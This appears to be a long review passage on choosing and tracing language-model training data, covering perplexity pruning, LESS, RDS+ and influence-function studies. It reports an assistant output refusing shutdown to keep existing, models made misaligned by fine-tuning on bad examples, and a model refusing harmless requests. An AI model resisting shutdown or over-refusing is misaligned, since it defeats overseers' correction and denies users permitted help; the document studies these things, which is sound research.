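Training on passages from the middle of the perplexity ranking worked best. When a 52-billion-parameter model scored the passages, training on the middle 50% lowered the new model's perplexity on test text by 0.97% compared with training on everything, and training on the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. The passages with the lowest perplexity made the worst training data. Selecting by EL2N or memorisation did about as well as random selection, although both took far more compute than the simplest perplexity scores.

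Gains of about 1% are small, and the test favoured typical text because its passages came from the same web data as the training passages. When Marion and colleagues fine-tuned the models on six classification tasks, a model trained on one of the EL2N subsets was the most accurate on each task instead. However, the best share of data to keep ranged from 10% to 70%, and accuracy on two tasks was close to 50% whichever data was used. Perplexity pruning also helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but random pruning sometimes beat the full dataset at that size too.

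Later work explains why the middle of the perplexity range might do well. High perplexity can indicate unusual but useful text or garbage, and a filter that removes the garbage helps even if it can't rank the rest. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that quality filtering helps pretraining mainly by removing bad data at scale. It advises against pretraining on a tiny "golden" subset because such subsets lack diversity.

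### More compute, less filtering

The best share of data to keep also depends on how much compute is available. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked documents by their match to a set of target tasks. In one collection of web text, the best share to keep grew from the top 3% to the top 10% as compute increased. It grew in proportion to compute to the power 0.14 in that collection and 0.25 in another, so ten times the compute made it about 1.4 times as large in the first and 1.8 times as large in the second.

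Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether training on unfiltered data eventually works best. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and applied five standard filters that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models of several sizes, repeating the data many times, and compared the lowest loss reached with each dataset.

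For a model with 15 million parameters, nearly all the filtered datasets were better than the unfiltered text, however long it trained. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave better results than every filtered dataset. A model with 330 million parameters even benefited from extra documents with their words in random order, except when these outnumbered the original text eight to one. The researchers expected it to benefit in that case too with longer training. The shuffled documents still showed which words tend to occur together, and a large enough model could learn this without getting worse at normal word order.

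Keeping all the data is not yet practical advice for anyone training on the whole web. Mohri and colleagues project that, for all 240 trillion tokens of their archive, training on unfiltered text would overtake training on text passed through one standard filter at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. They also expect text with wrong facts, such as repeated claims that Copenhagen is the capital of France, to be harmful at any scale. A difficulty score would be a poor way to find such text, because the text will score as easy once a model has learned the error.

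The result doesn't directly contradict Marion and colleagues, because it comes from tests of rules and quality classifiers, not difficulty scores. But it is a reason for caution about results from a 124-million-parameter model, since removing data should help most when the model is small and trained with little compute.

### Useful for which task?

A difficulty score ranks an example the same way whatever the model is for. Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, measured how much usefulness depends on the task and the stage of training. They trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of computer code and then took 20,000 new code samples. For each sample they made one training step and recorded

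one-step influence = loss on a task before the step − loss on it after the step.

Influence on one task was a poor predictor of influence on most others. The scores for four sets of Python tasks showed no notable correlation with one another. The scores for the Python, Java and C++ versions of HumanEval had correlations above 0.5, so task similarity mattered more than a shared language. Influence also changed during training. The ranking after 20 billion tokens had a correlation of only 0.26 with the ranking after 100 billion, while the rankings after 80 and 100 billion tokens had a correlation of 0.69.

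Perplexity did not identify the influential samples. Average influence hardly varied from low to high perplexity, and its pattern differed between tasks. GPT-4o's ratings of educational value did no better, since average influence tended to fall as the rating rose from 1 to 4. When Xing and colleagues continued training the model on the most influential half of the samples, it did better on most tasks than when they used the other half. This shows that the ranking contained useful information, but not how much the top half would beat a random half.

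LESS applies the same idea to instruction tuning, using gradients instead of trial steps. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, start from a few examples of the target task and look for training data whose gradients would lower the loss on them. They adapt TracIn in two ways. The first is to replace the training example's gradient with the update that Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, would make from it. The second is to divide by the lengths of both vectors:

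LESS score = the sum over checkpoints of η × the cosine of the angle between the target's gradient and the example's Adam update.

Cosine similarity corrects a bias towards short answers. The gradient for an answer is the average over its tokens, and token gradients partly cancel when averaged. If they pointed in independent directions, the average gradient for a 100-token answer would have a fifth of the magnitude of that for a 4-token answer. Short answers would then dominate the selection under TracIn's dot product, which Xia and colleagues found markedly hurt performance.

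To save compute, the method calculates gradients only for a small set of added parameters, under 2% of the model's total, and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. It first trains these parameters on a random 5% of the data for four epochs. Without this step, the selected data gave an average accuracy of 46.2 on three benchmarks, compared with 46.0 for random selection and 49.3 for the full method.

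The researchers selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for each target. For TydiQA, which contains questions about passages in nine languages, they chose the training data using just one example from each language.

| Model | Data | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| | LESS 5% | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| | All | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |
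| Llama 2 13B | Random 5% | 53.4 | 53.0 | 47.0 |
| | LESS 5% | 54.0 | 54.6 | 50.6 |
| | All | 54.5 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Random 5% | 60.0 | 56.9 | 54.5 |
| | LESS 5% | 61.8 | 60.3 | 56.0 |
| | All | 60.4 | 57.7 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat the full dataset in five. For a Bengali question about a passage, it selected an English example of the same kind of task, while two simpler methods selected Bengali text from unrelated tasks. LESS's gains on a chosen target are therefore more convincing than the difficulty scores' results. But LESS uses information about what the test will look like, so its results don't show that gradients are a better guide than confidence or VoG when there is no target.

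Like TracIn, LESS ignores how later training steps change an example's effect, and it gives two identical examples the same high score.

### Larger pools and random baselines

Most tests of instruction selection choose about 10,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 to 200,000. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also used a pool of 5.8 million, which is closer to what developers work with. The table shows the average score of Llama 2 7B on seven benchmarks after training on 10,000 selected examples. Balanced random selection draws equally from each source in the pool.

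| Method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

All the difficulty scores did worse than random selection, and they did even worse with the larger pool. The hardest 10,000 examples are 5% of the small pool but under 0.2% of the large one, so selecting from the large pool picks more extreme examples. If the very hardest examples are mostly broken or strange, this would make the selection worse. Selecting from the middle of the perplexity ranking, which had worked for pretraining, did slightly worse than random selection.

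IFD is related to PVI. It divides the loss on the answer given the question by the loss on the answer alone, so a high value means the question helps little. Its results varied widely between benchmarks, which its average obscures. With the large pool, IFD scored 44.6 on AlpacaEval, which tests general chat, against 29.0 for balanced random selection, but on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, it scored 46.6 against 78.0. Ivison and colleagues found that IFD favoured particular sources of data, so it may have worked mostly by changing the mix of tasks, much as VoG seemed to do for the voice assistant.

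RDS+, the best method, uses the model's hidden states rather than gradients. It averages them over each text, weighted by position, and selects the training examples most similar to examples of the target task. Xia and colleagues had tested an earlier version that used only the last token's hidden state, and on Llama 2 7B it did worse than random selection on all three benchmarks. Small changes in how a method represents a text can evidently have a large effect on how well it works.

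Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, examined separately how the data is represented and how examples are chosen. They divided a pool of training examples into ten groups by distance from the target examples and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each. The loss on the target examples rose consistently with distance only when the data was represented by LESS gradients. In the closest group, however, selection with an ordinary text-embedding model gave better results than LESS on four of five tasks, despite a higher loss.

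The original rule in LESS, which picks the training examples with the highest similarity to any target example, did poorly. Nayak and colleagues suggest that its picks may help with only some of the target examples. Picking the most similar training example for each target example in turn worked better for small subsets, so covering all the target examples also matters when selecting data for a particular task. As subsets grew towards 10,000 examples, the advantage over random selection shrank, and random selection often matched or beat popular methods. With a different pool of training data, the two representations that need less compute matched or beat LESS.

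*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) had already found something similar for selection without a target. No method for choosing 10,000 examples from large, varied pools consistently beat random selection by more than a point. None of the differences was statistically significant, though a comparison with only five random samples could easily miss a small real gain.

Some recent results are more favourable to selection. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that several methods of choosing a tenth of the data beat the full dataset in nearly every test, though the best existing method varied by benchmark. This shows that much of the full dataset was redundant or harmful, but a random tenth might have done as well. In *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), choosing about 8,000 examples to suit a target gave a lower test loss than choosing them at random or choosing those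 the model was most uncertain about. The gain was small when the training and target data came from the same source, as one would expect if random selection already covers the target.

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) reverses the preference for hard examples. It keeps the instructions fixed and chooses, for each one, the available answer that is most probable under the base model before fine-tuning. A request can be difficult even when its answer is worded in a way the model is likely to produce, and a single score for the pair can't separate the difficulty of the request from the wording of the answer.

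### The cost of scoring

Most difficulty scores require training on all the data first. Pandia and colleagues estimate that confidence, variability and VoG each take 9 times as much compute as perplexity, which needs only one pass through the data. PVI takes 18 times as much because it needs two fine-tuned models. The VoG estimate covers only the training run, so calculating gradients at three checkpoints would add to it.

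Scoring with confidence requires training on all the data, which takes 9 times as much compute as that single pass. Training on a quarter of the data then takes another 2.25 times as much, for a total of 11.25, compared with 9 for simply training on everything. Because the scoring run already produces a model trained on all the data, the score saves compute only if the engineer reuses the subset or already has the checkpoints.

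Calculating perplexity can also take a lot of compute if the model is large. By the same estimation method, scoring the web text with a 52-billion-parameter model took Marion and colleagues about 32 times as much compute as training the small model on the resulting data. They found that larger scoring models gave better rankings, so a smaller one would have saved compute but lost some of the benefit.

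LESS took 48 hours on one A100 GPU to calculate the gradients of 270,000 examples. The engineer can reuse these gradients for any number of target tasks, and each new selection takes under a minute. At that rate, calculating gradients for the pool of 5.8 million examples would take about 1,000 hours, which explains why Ivison and colleagues left LESS out of the larger comparison. Xia and colleagues found that a model with only 14 million parameters could usefully select data for much larger ones, although Xing and colleagues found that small models predicted the influence of individual code samples poorly.

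Even RDS+, which needs only one forward pass over the pool, takes too much compute to be worthwhile for a small training set. If all texts are equally long, scoring 5.8 million examples takes about 97 times as much compute as training on 10,000 of them for two epochs. Ivison and colleagues found that the extra compute was worthwhile only when they selected about 326,000 examples or more. At that size, RDS+ averaged 50.9 when selecting for all seven benchmarks at once, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection and 50.8 for training on the whole pool.

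## Finding the data behind a particular behaviour

Suppose a chatbot names the wrong capital for Australia and also refuses a harmless question about kitchen knives. An engineer looking for the training texts behind each mistake needs a separate ranking for each. VoG, EL2N and the other difficulty scores provide only one ranking, so a strange text about chess would rank above an ordinary text about knives in both searches.

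Attribution methods start from a query, which is the output or behaviour to explain. Gradient methods need the query expressed as a number that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, such as the log-probability of a chatbot's answer.

### How the query shapes the answer

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tested influence functions on BERT classifiers trained on 10,000 examples each. For each test text, they removed the 10% of training examples with the most positive influence on the model's prediction and retrained the model. Its confidence in that prediction fell by 6.0% on film reviews and 11.6% on sentence pairs. Removing a random 10% lowered confidence by 1.7% on the reviews and hardly changed it on the pairs.

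One test pair had the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". The most influential training pairs were about unrelated subjects, but in all of them the two sentences shared most of their words. This also suggested a possible shortcut: the model may have labelled the test pair correctly because of the shared words, not because it had learned how the passive works.

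A query about a whole sentence can pick up the wrong feature of it. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model prefers "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". A training text about playground injuries may make both sentences more probable, which explains nothing about the preference. Subtracting removes what the two sentences have in common:

contrast = influence on the correct sentence − influence on the incorrect sentence.

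If the injury text has an influence of 0.40 on the correct sentence and 0.39 on the other, its contrast is the difference, 0.01. A text about a king who blamed himself might have influences of 0.20 and 0.05, for a contrast of 0.15. The king text then ranks higher by contrast, even though the injury text has more influence on the correct sentence.

The best method can also depend on the kind of query, because shared words are a much better guide to the source of a fact than to the source of a style. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on literary texts, and had each write new sentences. They then trained each model for one more step on the texts that a method ranked highest, and measured how much the probability of the generated sentence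 changed. On Wikipedia, the top text from BM25, a keyword search that gives rare words more weight, changed the probability by 159%, compared with 134% for the researchers' own gradient method. On the literary texts, the top 20 texts changed it by 104% for BM25 and 471% for the gradient method.

This measure counts a change in either direction as a success, so a text that made the sentence less likely would also score well. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the literary model without the top-ranked texts. Loss on the generated sentences rose most when their method chose the texts to remove, but they checked only four sentences.

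### Training with and without a property

A training text may score highly only because it shares an incidental feature with the query, so a high score doesn't show that the text gave the model the behaviour in question. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, designed a test in which they knew where the behaviour came from. They removed every sentence with a chosen property from a training set, then trained one GPT-2-type model on the full set and another on the reduced set. They kept only the queries that the model trained on the full set got right and the other got wrong. A good attribution method should trace those queries back to the removed sentences.

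The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical, and the others were facts linking two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. The researchers ranked about 5 million sentences by contrast, using three methods: gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC. The table shows the highest share of top-ten sentences that had the property, for the models trained on the most data.

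| Property | Example of the contrast | Best attribution method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
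| Facts, mixed public-domain text | "Paris is in France", not "Paris is in Germany" | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | The same | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC was the best on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar was the best on facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three methods. Correcting for curvature therefore helped, but for queries about a reflexive or a fact, most of the top ten results were other sentences even with the best method.

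BM25's results depend heavily on which words differ between the paired sentences. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ by one word, so BM25 returns sentences that contain "himself", nearly all of which are reflexives. The two sentences about Paris differ only in the country, so BM25 returns any sentence that mentions France. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone, BM25 did much better on facts. Its perfect score on reflexives and its low score on facts are therefore poor guides to how well keyword search would work in practice.

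An engineer investigating a real output often has no incorrect sentence to subtract. Ranking training data by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for questions, facts and sentences with "there", but it wasn't enough for reflexives or words that need a negative.

The methods also tended to find sentences containing the same word as the query. Among the top-ten sentences with words that need a negative, about 30% contained a different word of this kind from the one in the query. For example, a query about "anymore" might return a sentence with "at all". The share was 11% for "there" and under 3% on average for the other two properties. The methods may therefore have matched particular words more than the grammatical rule behind them.

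The facts were harder to isolate than the grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts for which the corpus had enough evidence. The model trained on filtered text lost only 261 of these. It still answered about 400 correctly, even though the researchers had removed the sentences they could find that named both entities. It must have relied on sentences the filter missed, on less direct evidence, or on how common an answer is in general.

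### Errors or indirect evidence?

For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. Some of the 66% are probably errors. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to dividing each score by the length of the gradient, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight.

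But a sentence that mentions Warsaw without Poland can still help a model answer "Warsaw", because it makes the name more probable in general, and such sentences are far more common than those that mention both. The scoring counted only sentences with both entities as hits. Yet if an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, the researchers removed the sentences that named it alone as well as those that named both. For these rarer entities, the "misses" include sentences whose removal may have made the model lose the fact. The 66% is therefore not an error rate. To test whether the single-entity sentences mattered, someone would have to remove only those and retrain the model.

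Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this kind of experiment for grammar. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they ranked the sentences using influence functions, set aside those that directly contained it, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained the models from the same starting parameters with the same data order.

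Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for every phenomenon in all five models, with an extra loss of 3 to 44 percentage points and a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the queries lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones. The effect was also specific, since removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points. Removing the influential sentences changed the behaviour, so many of those without the property were real evidence for it.

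Whether a sentence counts as direct evidence also depends on how narrowly researchers define the property. In one of the phenomena, a reflexive has to match the right noun when a relative clause comes between them, as in "patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". Dai and colleagues class "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" as indirect evidence because it has no relative clause. Sindlinger and colleagues studied reflexives in general, so they would probably have counted it as a hit.

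The largest losses were on phenomena the models had barely learned, where removing data may only have shifted preferences tied to the test's sentence templates. The filters may also have missed some direct examples, since nobody checked a sample of the removed sentences by hand.

### Earlier findings in larger models

Researchers had already noticed that influential texts often have no obvious connection to the output. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) compared models with 810 million and 52 billion parameters. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would prefer to continue existing. The smaller model's 20 most influential texts had little in common with the query beyond short strings of words. One was a news report about a government that had "no right to continue existing". The larger model's most influential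 text was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and another top text described a man close to death in a desert.

The researchers found the same shift towards abstract similarity in programming, mathematics and role-play, and across languages. They also found that a training text had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. For example, the text "Canberra is the capital of Australia" would have little influence on how the model completes "The capital of Australia is".

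These results are estimates, and the researchers did not retrain the large models to test them. They checked the estimates against the PBRF, which describes a small move from the trained parameters. They also searched only part of the pretraining data and left out the fine-tuning that had turned the model into an assistant. The science-fiction scene may have contributed to the refusal, but the study doesn't show that the assistant would have agreed to a shutdown if the scene had been missing from its training data.

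Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared factual questions with simple mathematics. For each question, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The answer appeared in a question's top 500 documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematics questions, it appeared for two questions with the smaller model and none with the larger.

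The influential documents for mathematics questions tended to show a method instead. For questions about the slope of a line between two points, documents with the slope formula or code to compute it ranked in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one such question usually helped with others that used different numbers. Factual questions mostly lacked this pattern, as did control questions that looked like mathematics but needed no reasoning.

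Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from the data instead of looking up answers. They acknowledge that the documents that mattered most for reasoning may instead have been too rare to appear in their sample of 5 million, which is a small part of the pretraining data. They consider this unlikely because answers to many of the arithmetic steps were in the sample and ranked low.

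They also tested their method by removing influential examples from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on reasoning and reading tasks fell more than after removing random examples. But they did not remove pretraining documents, so no retraining experiment directly supports the claim about procedures.

### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

Engineers concerned with safety usually want to explain a tendency, such as giving harmful advice, that no single answer fully represents. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore changed the query. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and researchers can often find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait. If **v** is the direction for "evil" and **a** is the list of activations, the query becomes

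concept activation = **v** · **a**.

The rest of the influence function stays the same. The method estimates which training examples pushed the model's activations towards the trait, rather than which examples made a particular answer more likely.

One test answer recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions returned training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. When the query was the concept, the top examples were about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

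The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated requests. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions or faulty mathematics. Another model rated how "evil" the answers were.

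Removing the most influential examples and retraining substantially lowered the behaviour's rating, while training only on the most influential ones raised it. For the insecure code, training on the full dataset gave a rating near 1 out of 100, and training on a selected subset gave one about ten times as high. Concept queries worked better than ordinary queries on all four datasets.

A much simpler method, which scores each training example by its own activation along **v** and needs no gradients, often came close to the full method. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for the full method. It sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics, which looks nothing like the evil answers it led to, but it gave the best result on a real set of assistant conversations. Fine-tuning on that whole set raised the model's evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its score for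 following instructions from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on the safest 5% gave the same score of 67 and an evil rating of only 0.8. These ratings are low on a 100-point scale, so there was little misbehaviour to remove.

### When removing the data changes little

The synthetic datasets suit attribution because half the examples are known to be bad and the behaviour disappears without them. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee tried the same approach on habits that a model picks up in ordinary fine-tuning (*data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

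For each behaviour, the researchers removed the 10% or 25% of examples that an attribution method ranked highest, then retrained the model. They tried EK-FAC, methods based on activations, and a language model that read and scored every example. For most behaviours, none of these did better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contained words such as "feelings" together with "valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less. The exception was refusal, which fell when they removed the top examples and returned when they added such examples to a model trained only on coding problems.

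That coding-only model explains part of the failure. It showed all the other behaviours to some degree, although its fine-tuning data contained no conversations about feelings or politics. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model learned these habits in earlier training and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. If so, no ranking of the fine-tuning examples could have found the cause, because it lies outside that data.

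They also tested their methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless examples, removing half the data each time. The last column shows how often the retrained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
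| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a classifier trained on activations) | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method, but the resulting model gave twice as many misaligned answers. Either the bad examples that the activation method removed must have done more harm, or EK-FAC must have missed some of the worst. With 800 answers per model, EK-FAC's lead over random removal is about the size of its standard error. Kowal and colleagues found influence functions more useful on similar data, so the result may depend on the dataset and on how the researchers wrote the query.

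The simplest method did best here because a reader can recognise risky financial advice. Gradients should be most useful when the training data behind a behaviour doesn't resemble it, but researchers also have the fewest known answers to test them against in those cases.

### Deleting, repeating or rewriting

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues reported that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertain convergence in fine-tuning. More fundamentally, they argued that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

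In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether influence methods choose the wrong examples or whether deleting the chosen examples is too weak an intervention. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence on 300 such questions and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. One example near the top was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with an answer explaining that a fictional character has none.

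They then retrained each model after one of three changes to the selected examples: deleting them, doubling their weight, or keeping the questions and rewriting the answers. Deleting and doubling had small, unstable effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting the answers as abstentions made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as direct answers made them abstain less. Rewriting the same number of random examples had a smaller effect in both cases.

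The researchers repeated the experiment for refusals of harmful requests, using one 7-billion-parameter model. The table covers two of their safety tests, and higher scores mean safer behaviour. "Selected" examples are those with the most positive estimated influence on refusal.

| Change | WildJailbreak, selected | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, selected | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
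| None | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Deleted | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Weight doubled | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Rewritten as refusals | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Rewritten as compliance | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

If the influence estimates were accurate, deleting the selected examples should have weakened refusal and doubling their weight should have strengthened it. Instead, deleting them did less damage than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight slightly lowered both scores. Rewriting examples had much larger effects, but on WildJailbreak, teaching the model to comply did almost as much damage with random examples as with selected ones.

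Rewriting the selected answers as refusals improved safety scores but lowered the XSTest score from 0.52 to 0.25. XSTest includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the researchers attribute the drop to the model refusing too much. That can't be the whole explanation, because rewriting the same answers as compliance also lowered the score to 0.25.

The success of rewriting shows that influence functions can find good places to edit the data, which may be enough for an engineer who wants to change a model. It doesn't show that the original answer caused the behaviour, because rewriting an example changes what the model learns from it. Deletion is the relevant test for establishing why a model behaved as it did, or whose data was responsible, and deleting the selected examples did little better than deleting random ones.

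### How far the methods agree

If attribution methods agreed, an engineer could use the fastest one or have more confidence in a shared result. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families: those based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets and compared how the methods scored 1,000 documents in each case.

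Rankings from the gradient and embedding families had almost no correlation, with similar results across models. Methods within a family agreed better, but not always on the full ranking. Kowal and colleagues also found correlations of only about 0.4 between ordinary influence functions and concept influence on most of their datasets, although the two methods differ only in the query.

Schoenegger and Roth did not remove data and retrain, so their results don't show which family of methods finds the examples that change behaviour. But because agreement was low, filtering a large dataset with keyword search before applying influence functions could discard many of the documents that influence functions would rank highest.

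Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was high for simple gradient similarity and influence functions, even though their full rankings had negligible correlation. They interpret this as agreement about the relative importance of individual documents.

The measure is more lenient than it sounds because it fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative. If one method ranks three documents A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, a negative weight predicts every pair correctly. With a single score as the input, an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of either about 0.5 or about −0.5. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero therefore suggests that the two methods agree on some queries and rank documents in opposite orders on others.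 An engineer who used gradient similarity in place of influence functions would need to know which queries have reversed rankings.
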